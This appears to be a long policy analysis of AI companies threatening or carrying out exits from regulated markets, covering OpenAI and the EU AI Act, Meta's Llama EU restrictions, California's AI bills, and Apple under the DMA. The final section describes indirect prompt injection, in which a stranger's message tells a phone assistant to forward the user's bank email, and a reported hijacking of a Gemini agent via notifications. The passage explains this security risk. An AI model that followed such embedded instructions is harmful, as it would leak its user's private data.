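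Concern about setting a precedent also strengthens a regulator's bargaining position. Schelling argued that the advantage goes to the side that can point to many other negotiations in which a concession would hurt it. A global AI company can do this, but so can a regulator that supervises dozens of firms and would face the same demand from each if it conceded to one. A regulator that only enforces a statute can also truthfully say that it has no power to change the rule, so the firm must direct its threat at the legislature.

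### Why a good rule can drive a firm out

A regulator may be right to keep a rule even when it is sure that a departing firm could not comply. The reason can be seen in Baron and Myerson's model, where a regulator does not know a monopolist's cost and wants to maximise a weighted sum of the benefit to consumers and the firm's profit.

Baron and Myerson mention that a regulator can simply get around the missing information by letting the firm keep the entire benefit its product creates. The firm would then choose the efficient price on its own, but consumers would gain nothing. To do better for consumers, the regulator offers prices and subsidies that depend on the cost the firm reports. The terms must let the firm avoid a loss and must leave it no reason to lie about its cost.

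Those two conditions conflict when costs may be very high. Terms generous enough to keep a high-cost firm in business would also attract a low-cost firm, which could claim high costs and keep the difference. Very high costs are rare, so the regulator would usually overpay, and more generous terms would increase the overpayment. At some point the regulator does better to set terms that a very high-cost firm will refuse, and to accept the chance that the firm has such costs and leaves.

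Most AI regulators cannot pay firms to comply, so a later version of the model is closer to their position. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, removed the subsidies and found conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap. Under some conditions, the best cap keeps the firm in the market whatever its costs. Otherwise, the best policy may exclude the firm if its costs are high.

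The same trade-off arises when a safety rule applies to many firms. In an invented example, ten firms each offer an AI service worth $50 million a year to the public under a weak rule that all of them can meet. A strict rule would raise that to $80 million, after compliance costs, for each firm that stays. If one firm left, the public would get $720 million from the other nine, compared with $500 million from all ten under the weak rule. The strict rule is better as long as at least seven firms stay, since six would provide only $480 million.

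Exempting only the firms that cannot comply would be better still, but the regulator does not know which firms those are, and all ten would apply for the exemption. An exemption works better if it has a drawback that only a firm unable to comply would accept, such as a limit on the number of users.

These models do not determine how strict an AI rule should be. They assume that the regulator knows the range of possible costs and can put a value on everything the public gains or loses, which is rarely true of a new technology. How sure a regulator should be before revising a rule also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

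### What the simple model leaves out

The Bayesian example assumes that the firm knows whether it can comply, but under legal uncertainty it does not. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule is unmeetable, a 20% chance that it is unclear and a 50% chance that it is clear and meetable, and that firms would make a costly withdrawal 80%, 60% and 10% of the time in those cases. After a withdrawal, there is a 59% chance that the rule is unmeetable, a 29% chance that it is unclear and a 12% chance that the firm knew it could comply. A regulator that ignored the unclear case would rewrite a rule that may only have needed better guidance.

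Different parts of a company can also judge the same rule differently. Its engineers may believe they can meet the rule in eight months while its lawyers advise against launching at all. Schelling pointed out that an agent who bargains for someone else can have different incentives from the person they represent. A legal department that gets the blame for fines but not for lost sales will tend to recommend withdrawal. The company may then leave a market where it could have complied, without anyone intending to pressure the regulator. If it says publicly that compliance is impossible, it may sincerely believe this and be wrong.

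Motives can also change during a single exit. Suppose a firm needs eight months after the deadline to finish its work but stays away for 20. It could not comply for the first eight months, but it could have returned during the other 12. It may also have been lobbying for a weaker rule from the first day, while it was still unable to comply.

The largest omission is probably reputation. Spence limited his model to people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signals, but large AI companies deal with the same regulators year after year. Schelling explained that carrying out a threat at a loss can be worthwhile because it makes later threats more credible. The firm that earns $90 million a month would lose $150 million on average by leaving, but it might leave anyway if it expected several more disputes with the same regulator. Repeated dealings can also encourage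 honesty, since regulators will be less likely to believe a firm's next claim if it says it cannot comply and then complies a month later.

A firm with a reputation to protect also needs a respectable way to back down. Schelling noticed that negotiators look for a new interpretation of their original position that lets them concede without seeming to. New guidance from the regulator can give a firm that excuse, so one that returns once a rule is clearer but no weaker may have been bluffing.

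## What happened after AI firms threatened to leave?

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the sidelines of a panel at University College London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the law. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that he said OpenAI would try to comply first, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". His main objection was that the draft might classify large models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would add safety requirements. Perrigo does not report Altman naming a specific requirement that OpenAI would be technically unable to meet.

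Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, answered the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. He offered firms a voluntary pact to help them prepare for the law. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety, its systems were not fit for the European market.

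On 26 May, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn. Legislators had not changed the draft in the two days since his threat, so any requirement that OpenAI could not meet then was still in it. The retraction therefore suggests that Altman had not concluded that compliance was impossible, and his threat had done little to commit OpenAI to leaving.

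Some observers doubted that Altman was making a threat. The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) argued that he was stating the obvious, because a company that cannot obey a law has to leave. But in the same week he called the draft overregulation, said he had heard it would be "pulled back", and suggested changing the definition of a general-purpose AI system. A warning combined with a specific request looks more like bargaining, even if the warning is true. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, replied that he did not see "any dilution happening anytime soon", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has no plans to leave the EU* (2023).

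### What OpenAI had already asked for

OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act for almost a year. In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. That September, the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper with four main requests.

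In the paper, OpenAI argued that the drafts would accidentally capture low-risk systems and slow safety improvements. It did not claim that it would be unable to comply. Eight months later, Altman mentioned "technical limits", a different and much vaguer kind of objection.

The first request concerned general-purpose systems. One draft exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would discourage companies from looking for misuse. It proposed exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

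The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, removed the problem without adopting OpenAI's wording. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk because it is part of certain regulated products or because it is meant for a listed use, such as evaluating job candidates. A model does not become high-risk merely because someone could use it that way. But the Act created separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their providers must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the European Commission is reviewing this threshold. OpenAI had offered to assess and reduce misuse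 in return for an exemption, and the Act made similar work compulsory for the largest models.

OpenAI's second request was to delete an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it generated text that people could mistake for human writing, or realistic fake audio and video. The company feared that the amendment would cover both GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E, and wanted legislators to rely on the Act's transparency rules instead, for example by requiring watermarks. The final Act largely met this request. Its list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has no entry for generated content. Providers must instead mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format, as the European Commission explains, and those who publish deepfakes must generally disclose that the content is artificial.

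OpenAI's third request, for an exception to the rules on reassessing modified systems, failed. Providers of high-risk systems must carry out a "conformity assessment", a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after any substantial modification. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made to improve safety, unless the provider could reasonably expect them to cause harm. The European Commission's *Article 43*, as adopted in 2024, exempts only changes to a system that keeps learning after its release, and only if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A company that changes the architecture of a hiring tool to make it less biased may therefore have to assess it again. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, though, the company does the assessment itself, without waiting for an outside body. OpenAI had admitted in a footnote that these assessments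 might not apply to it, since it mainly supplied general-purpose systems. The EU's Digital Omnibus has since amended the article.

Finally, OpenAI asked legislators to narrow the high-risk categories for education and employment. It said a system that helps people write job descriptions or exam questions should not have to meet the same requirements as one that selects applicants. It proposed limiting the employment category to systems meant to make decisions about people. Legislators kept the broader category of systems used for "recruitment or selection". However, Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. A tool that only polishes a job description would probably qualify. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system, and the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

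OpenAI therefore got most of what it sought in two requests, avoided the classification it feared in the other major dispute, and lost on safety updates. The high-risk rules for listed uses will not apply until 2 December 2027, more than four years after Altman's remark, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. So nobody yet knows from experience how hard they are to meet.

### Did the threat change the law?

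Altman's threat came too late to explain OpenAI's most important gain, the removal of general-purpose AI from the list of high-risk systems in the Parliament's draft. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 26 April 2023, four weeks before he spoke in London, that the Parliament's negotiators had already made this change. The Parliament's committees approved their text on 11 May, also before the threat. His objection still had some basis, because the member states' version allowed the Commission to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems later.

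Ordinary lobbying fits the timing better. OpenAI sent its paper in September 2022, and the amendment on generated content was gone by the time the Parliament voted in June 2023. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said an exemption added after OpenAI raised its concerns very much met the company's wishes on systems that only assist human decisions.

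This is good evidence that the changes suited OpenAI, but not that OpenAI caused them. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, not on those that build general-purpose systems. A group of trade associations published a joint paper on the subject, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. The US government also called such duties burdensome, technically difficult and "in some cases impossible", in a document quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). With so many parties making similar requests, it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's paper added. Some legislators may simply have found the argument convincing.

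The American document gave a better reason than Altman did for thinking the rule was mismatched. A supplier of a general-purpose system may not know how its customers use it, and so may be unable to manage the risks of each use. That would be a real capacity gap, at least for a company that publishes its model for anyone to download. It was a weaker defence for OpenAI, which sold GPT-3 through an API and described in its white paper how it reviewed new customers and monitored their use. Though OpenAI did not know everything its customers did, it could find out far more than a supplier with no ongoing connection to them.

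Altman's threat could have influenced the later negotiations, since the Parliament, the Commission and the member states did not agree on the Act until December 2023. But France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models that autumn, and their wish to protect European developers such as France's Mistral is a more obvious explanation for any softening. The final duties on the largest models were also more detailed than anything OpenAI had requested in 2022, so if Altman meant to obtain lighter rules for the most powerful models, he at best partly succeeded.

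OpenAI stayed in the EU and signed the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models in 2025, which is decent evidence that it considered the final rules workable. This does not prove that Altman was bluffing in 2023, because the final law differed from the draft he had criticised.

### What Italy showed about OpenAI's capacity

OpenAI had just shown that it could leave a European country and return quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned the company from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on so much personal data, and did not check users' ages. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March.

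OpenAI's suspension of ChatGPT in Italy was a regulatory exit, but not much of a bargaining tactic. OpenAI could hardly run the service there without processing Italians' data, so blocking it was the simplest way to obey the order. On 12 April, the Garante published a list of measures OpenAI had to take, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after the suspension.

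It added a clearer privacy notice, a form for people in Europe to object to the use of their data for training, and an age declaration for Italian users. These changes needed lawyers and web developers but no new model. They are a fairly clear case of requirements a firm could meet quickly once it knew what the regulator wanted. The speed suggests that legal uncertainty, or perhaps an earlier lack of urgency, had been a larger obstacle than engineering.

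The Garante also wanted people to be able to correct false information that ChatGPT generated about them. OpenAI complied with other demands but said that correction was technically impossible at the time. It offered to erase the information instead, and the Garante let the service return on that basis.

The Garante accepted enough changes to let ChatGPT operate again, but this did not prove that the service complied with the GDPR. The Decoder noted in May that data protection authorities were still reviewing it. The Italian demands were also much narrower than the AI Act's high-risk requirements. OpenAI's success in adding forms and notices within a month does little to show whether it could have documented and controlled the risks of every use of GPT-4.

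### California and the firms that stayed

In California, the warnings were mostly about where AI companies would put their offices and staff. Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature debated in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The shutdown requirement especially worried developers of open-weight models. In August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for better opportunities.

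Wiener replied that this made no sense because the bill would cover any developer of such a model that did business in California, wherever it was based, so a company could not escape it by moving to Texas. He added that the technology industry had also predicted that companies would leave over the state's data privacy law, and that they had not.

His answer was a good one about large developers, which were unlikely to give up customers in a state of nearly 40 million people. It was a less complete reply to Kwon, who had written about people as well as companies. An engineer who wanted to found a small company might choose another state because California seemed hostile to AI, even if the bill never applied to her. California would then lose some talent and tax revenue, but that would not mean anyone was unable to comply.

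Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so nobody found out whether the predictions were right. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and size and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California. Fear of losing them may have influenced him, but it was not his stated reason.

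Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before it passed and published a compliance framework in December 2025. The other leading developers based in California, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, also kept their offices there and continued to offer their models to Californians.

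The companies' decision to stay after SB 53 shows that they could tolerate a transparency law, but it is weak evidence of what they would have done under SB 1047, which would have required much more. SB 53 does not require companies to be able to shut a model down, and they were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before it passed.

OpenAI's position had also changed. In August 2025, while California lawmakers were considering SB 53, it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had joined the EU's Code of Practice or agreed to testing by the US government. Altman had spoken of leaving Europe two years earlier. OpenAI probably preferred one set of obligations to several, but it is unlikely to have recommended rules that it thought nobody could meet.

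The possibility of leaving California came up again in September 2025, this time over OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business, which a non-profit controlled. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if resistance to the restructuring grew too strong. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, which does not contradict the report, because a company can discuss an option without planning to use it.

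In late October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he would not oppose the restructuring. He said he had obtained commitments on safety and on the use of charitable assets, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if California sued. If that is accurate, OpenAI did not openly threaten to leave during the negotiations. But officials could have read about its internal discussion of leaving in the press, and Bonta counted the promise to stay among his achievements, which suggests that OpenAI's location had some bargaining value.

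### Moving an office or giving up customers

A company that moves its headquarters usually still has to follow the rules that apply to its products. The AI Act covers providers that offer models in the EU, wherever their offices are, and SB 1047 would have worked in much the same way in California. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have had to write the same safety plan. A firm that cannot comply gains nothing by moving unless it also stops serving the state, so a threat to relocate is hardly evidence that the firm is unable to comply. The threat can still be effective leverage because officials care about jobs and tax revenue.

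Some legal duties do depend on location. California's employment rules, for example, apply mainly to people who work there, and its attorney general oversees charities that hold assets in the state. Moving might reduce a company's future obligations under such laws, but it would not necessarily free OpenAI's non-profit from obligations attached to assets it already held.

Unlike relocating, withdrawing its models from the EU would have freed OpenAI from most future duties under the AI Act, even if it kept all its European offices. It would also have lost its European revenue, which makes such an exit more informative than a relocation. A partial withdrawal might not be enough, however. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rules can apply to a model even when it is built into another system, so a developer that closed its own European app but let another company sell a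 product based on its model there might still have duties. Leaving also does not cancel responsibility for past conduct. After OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, the Garante could still investigate what the company had already done with Italians' data.

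## Why did Meta withhold multimodal models from the EU?

In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold its next multimodal model, and later ones, from the EU. These models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text, belonged to Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. In a statement to Axios (*Scoop*, 2024), Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment." Meta was complaining about uncertainty and did not claim that compliance was impossible. After regulators clarified the law without changing its text, Meta returned to the EU with some products, but Llama's multimodal models stayed closed to European developers.

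### From the pause to Llama 4

The dispute began with Meta's plan to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram content from adults. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, about the plan in March 2024, according to DPC (2025). From 22 May, it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications with a link to an objection form. Fratta (2024), writing for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, said the plan covered public posts, comments and photos with their captions, but not private messages between friends.

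According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, a privacy group complained to authorities in 11 countries and said that Meta would also use non-public data going back to 2007. That contradicts Meta's account. On 14 June, Meta paused the training at the Irish regulator's request. It said it couldn't launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience". Axios called the request an order, but both Meta and the regulator described a pause that Meta agreed to, so Meta could have gone ahead and risked enforcement.

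A month later, Meta announced that it would withhold its multimodal models from the EU. Axios reported that Meta's problem was the GDPR, not the AI Act, and that Meta would still release a larger text-only Llama 3 there. When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, its *USE POLICY* denied European developers a licence to the multimodal versions. Durner recorded in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU.

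Meta used the same clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, and European developers lost more than they had with Llama 3.2, which included small text-only models they could still use. Both Llama 4 models that Meta published, Scout and Maverick, process images as well as text, so the clause covered the whole release.

### What the Llama 4 clause forbids

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the main licence rights from anyone domiciled in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there. These are the rights to use, copy, distribute, modify and build on the model, according to the licence text in a discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. The clause doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the model.

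Under the rules in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company in Lyon may not build a photo-search tool on Llama 4, but a competitor in Texas may build the same tool and sell it in France. The Texan company may even use developers in its Paris office. Those developers may not use the model for personal projects if they live in the EU, although they may use a finished product that contains it.

The clause therefore withheld the model from European developers much more than from European consumers. That is a strange way to protect Europeans' personal data, because the training data includes the same people whoever sells the product. But it may have lowered Meta's legal risk. A European company that built on Llama would have had good reason to ask Meta for proof that the training was lawful, and European regulators could easily have questioned both companies.

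### Why public posts are a legal problem

Meta relied on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis, which let it use the data of everyone who didn't object, without needing each person to agree beforehand. A company has to pass a three-step test to use this basis.

1. The company must have a lawful, real and clearly stated interest, such as building an assistant that understands Danish slang.
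2. It must need the personal data for that purpose. If licensed text or anonymised posts would work as well, it should use those.
3. People's own interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. Regulators consider what people could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards the company has added.

Public posts cause the most difficulty at the third step. Suppose that in 2011 a woman publicly posted a photo of a friend in a hospital bed. She might have expected strangers to see it, but she probably didn't expect a company to train AI on it. If the friend has no Facebook account, Meta's notification never reaches him. The photo also reveals something about his health, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. The law makes an exception for sensitive information that people have clearly made public themselves, but the friend didn't post the photo.

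Fratta promised that Meta would honour objections received before training began, both in that round and in later ones. Objections that arrive afterwards are harder to satisfy, because a trained model doesn't store photos as separate files that Meta could delete.

Images make these problems worse because a photo can also identify people in the background. This gives Meta a plausible reason for treating its multimodal models differently. Its text models had also avoided the disputed data. According to the Llama 3 documentation, Meta trained that model without Meta user data. By contrast, Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which cites the Llama 4 documentation, lists public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI among the training sources.

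However, Llama 4 came out before Meta began training on EU users' posts. If Meta kept to the pause, the posts in Llama 4's training data came from users elsewhere. Those posts could still show or mention Europeans, as an American's holiday photos from Rome would, but this is a smaller problem than the one that caused the pause.

### What regulators and a German court clarified

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, for a formal opinion so that the authorities would interpret the law consistently. The Board's December 2024 opinion accepted that a company can in principle rely on legitimate interests to train and run an AI model. The company still has to pass the three-step test, and authorities judge each case separately.

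The Board also said that a model developed with personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, the developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. If the developer broke the law during training, later use of the model can also be unlawful, which helps explain why a dispute about training could delay a release.

The opinion supported Meta's choice of legal basis but didn't approve its plan. Meta probably exaggerated when it wrote in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that the opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The DPC described the opinion as "general criteria" and said that Meta reassessed its proposal afterwards. Meta then gave users longer notice and an easier objection form, removed identifying details from data, added filters and rewrote its risk assessments.

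The Irish regulator allowed the training to go ahead but didn't certify it as lawful. In its statement of 21 May 2025, it required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked. On 23 May, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a request from a German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, to stop the training. After a summary review, the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that the safeguards sufficiently protected users. It also rejected a claim that Meta would combine data from its services in breach of the Digital Markets Act.

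Hamburg's data protection commissioner had opened an urgent procedure against Meta but dropped it within days of the Cologne ruling. Training began on 27 May, more than 11 months after the pause. The ruling was interim, so it left some doubt about how a court would decide after a full trial. In August, a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application because it wasn't urgent, which left the question open.

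The Board's opinion and Meta's new safeguards explain the timing of the renewed training better than looser AI rules do. *EU Loosens AI Regulations*, an article from a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, presents the training as Meta's response to looser rules, but the changes it describes concerned the AI Act and people's right to sue AI companies. Meta had paused because of data protection law.

### What rivals did under the same law

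In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered models in the EU that could interpret images. The closest comparison is probably Pixtral 12B, an open-weight model that reads images and text. The French company Mistral published it in September 2024, about two weeks before Llama 3.2. Its release makes it hard to argue that the GDPR ruled out open-weight multimodal models in general, though it doesn't prove that Mistral complied with the law.

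These companies used different data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had no large social network to draw on, so they relied more on web pages and licensed material. Google is closer to Meta, since it owns YouTube and deals directly with a huge number of users. Meta said that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. This is very likely true in the sense that any large collection of web pages contains some, but they didn't necessarily use the same kind of data as Meta or use it in the same way.

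Meta had some reason to feel unfairly treated, because its openness made its training plan easier to stop. It knew who its users were and notified them before training, so people could object and regulators could intervene. When a company copies a personal blog from the web, it usually doesn't tell the blogger, and a regulator may not ask questions until training is over.

However, Meta could have trained a multimodal model for Europe without its users' photos, as companies without social networks did. The model might have been worse or cost more to build, but those companies' releases suggest that it would have been feasible.

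### Inability, uncertainty or pressure

There is little evidence that Meta was unable to comply. The safeguards it eventually added were mostly notices, forms, filters and paperwork, which companies already knew how to produce. In June 2024 Meta said it couldn't launch its Meta AI assistant in the EU without local data, but it launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts.

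Open weights do make one kind of order impossible for Meta to carry out fully. If a regulator ordered Meta to delete an unlawful model, Meta could remove it from its own servers but not from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it. But Meta had the same problem with its text models, which it released in the EU. The problem would explain the different treatment only if Meta thought a deletion order was much more likely for a multimodal model.

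Legal uncertainty is a better explanation, especially for 2024. The UK had nearly the same law, and the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) says that the British regulator had also asked Meta to pause. Meta still planned to release the multimodal model there, and told Axios that EU regulators took much longer to interpret existing law. In September 2024, Meta announced that it would go ahead with training on British users' posts, while EU authorities were only beginning work on their opinion. Meta also held back AI products outside the EU, pausing generative AI tools in Brazil over data protection, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*.

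But Meta was also trying to influence the regulators' answer. The Decoder described the withholding at the time as an escalation of Meta's conflict with them. Six days before Llama 3.2 came out, Meta and dozens of other companies, including Spotify, published an open letter asking for quick and clear decisions that would allow AI training on European data. The companies warned that Europe could miss out on open multimodal models. Meta was withholding such models itself at the time, which made the warning more convincing.

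Meta gave up little by withholding the models from the EU. The Llama licence was royalty-free, so Meta lost no licence fees when it excluded European developers, and the exclusion hurt those developers more than it hurt Meta. Because Meta sacrificed so little, the exclusion is weak evidence that it couldn't comply. Delaying Meta AI was a bigger sacrifice, because it kept a consumer product out of apps that many Europeans used every day.

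Regulatory uncertainty probably explains the pause in training, and it is a reasonable explanation for excluding the EU from Llama 3.2. Meta also used that exclusion to press for the answer it wanted, and largely got it. Regulators let Meta train without asking each user for consent, but got stronger safeguards in return.

### Why the Llama 4 clause stayed

Meta kept withholding models from the EU after the law became clearer. It released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, nine days before announcing that it would resume training in the EU. Its lawyers may have written the EU restriction before they knew whether the Irish regulator would accept the new plan. That could explain its presence in April, but not why Meta kept it after May. In August 2026, Meta's FAQ still listed the restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

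Some commentators blamed the AI Act. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) suggested that the Act's transparency requirements were the reason for the clause, but cited no statement from Meta. The dates don't fit this explanation especially well, because a model released in April 2025 would have had until August 2027 to comply. The Act may have become a better reason after August 2025, because regulators might then have treated opening Llama 4 to European developers as a new release, with duties that applied at once.

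Meta may also have kept the clause out of inertia. The policy for Llama 3.3 contained it even though the 70-billion-parameter model was text only, as Meta's Hugging Face account confirmed in a reply to the user ptrdvn in the discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*. This suggests that Meta was copying its terms from one release to the next. Once it had moved on to newer models, it had little to gain by asking its lawyers to review the terms of the old ones.

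Meta changed its approach when it introduced the Muse models. On 9 July 2026, ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record from a service that tracks company terms, recorded that Meta had removed the ban on multimodal use in the EU from its API terms. By August, the new terms let Meta train on what customers submitted through a cheaper tier but not through the standard one, according to ConductAtlas. A separate policy listed places where the cheaper tier was unavailable. Meta could therefore restrict how it used data from a region without withholding the model there.

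In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which takes text, images and video, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The licence grants rights worldwide, with no EU exclusion. The EU hadn't relaxed the GDPR by July, so a commercial motive seems the likelier explanation for including it. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, described the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese competitors, and excluding the EU would have made that harder.

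The release of Muse Glimmer shows that Meta was willing to offer an open multimodal model under the GDPR once it had a strong reason to. It doesn't prove that Meta could have done so safely in September 2024, before the Board's opinion and perhaps with different training data, but it suggests that Meta kept the Llama 4 clause for so long more by choice than necessity.

Meta followed it in October with Muse Spark Open, another open-weight model, which the Dutch company Nebius also hosts, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Europeans still didn't have access to the Muse agent that month. But Meta offered it only in the US and Canada, according to *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure* (Ogouchi, 2026), so it was also unavailable in many countries with quite different laws.

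### Refusing the code of practice

Meta's later dispute over the AI Act took a different form. In July 2025, it refused to sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said Europe was on the wrong path on AI. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required.

The second objection concerns how much the EU was entitled to ask, not whether Meta could do it. If the code did demand more than the Act, Meta could decline the extra demands and still obey the law. The claim about uncertainty is harder to assess, because the code was meant to reduce uncertainty. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code, which suggests they found its terms workable.

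Refusing the code was a form of protest, not a regulatory exit. Meta kept its services in the EU and later offered new models there. It still had to meet the Act's duties but had to demonstrate compliance in some other way, which probably meant more work and closer questioning from regulators. Refusing also left Meta freer to argue for its own reading of the law.

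## Is Apple's withholding of Siri AI a matter of capacity or leverage?

Apple's trouble in Europe comes from what the iPhone lets other companies' software do, whereas Meta's came from the data it trained on. According to Infobae, Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and carry out tasks across several apps. If Apple gives its own assistant these abilities on the iPhone, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires it to let rival assistants use the same phone functions.

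### What Apple would have to open

Article 6(7) of the Act requires a gatekeeper to give developers free and effective "interoperability" with the hardware and software features its operating system controls, as the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) explains. In practice, a competitor's assistant must be able to work with the phone about as well as the gatekeeper's own. Apple is a gatekeeper for the iPhone and iPad operating systems, among other services.

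The Commission's July 2026 decision on Android is the clearest public guide to what this means for AI. It binds only Google, but MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that the Commission is making many of the same demands of Apple. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), Google must let rival assistants respond to their own wake words while the screen is off, and use the microphone, the camera and the contents of the screen. It must also let them operate other apps in the background by imitating taps and typing.

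An iPhone user might tell a rival assistant to move Friday's dinner to Saturday. The assistant would read the group chat, change the calendar entry and text everyone the new time, without the user opening an app.

### Why this is a hard security problem

An assistant like this reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Suppose a user asks it to summarise her unread messages, and one from an unknown number contains an instruction to forward her latest email from the bank. The language model receives her request and the stranger's message in the same input, and developers have no fully reliable way to make it follow only her instructions. If it follows the stranger's instruction, the phone's usual defences may not help, because she has already allowed the assistant to read her email and send messages.

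According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security firm SafeBreach hijacked one of Gemini's agents on Android through the text of notifications, without needing a malicious app on the phone. Google dealt with the weakness on its servers in November 2025, before SafeBreach published its findings.

The hijacking of Google's assistant supports Apple's claim that the danger is real. But that assistant ran on Google's own platform, and Siri AI also reads messages and acts in apps, so the risk alone is not a good reason to keep rivals out.

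Apple has a better argument about who could fix such a problem. It can change Siri AI within hours of learning about an attack, but it can't change a competitor's servers. A competitor can also mishandle data without an attack. Meta suspended a sharing feature in its Muse agent after researchers found that shared links could expose sensitive information, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Apple says it doesn't keep and can't read the personal data that Siri AI sends to its Private Cloud Compute servers. It can't guarantee the same for data that a rival assistant sends elsewhere.

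The DMA requires equal access and allows protective measures, so Apple has to make rival assistants roughly as safe as Siri AI. That is difficult, but much more achievable than making them perfectly safe, which no company could do.

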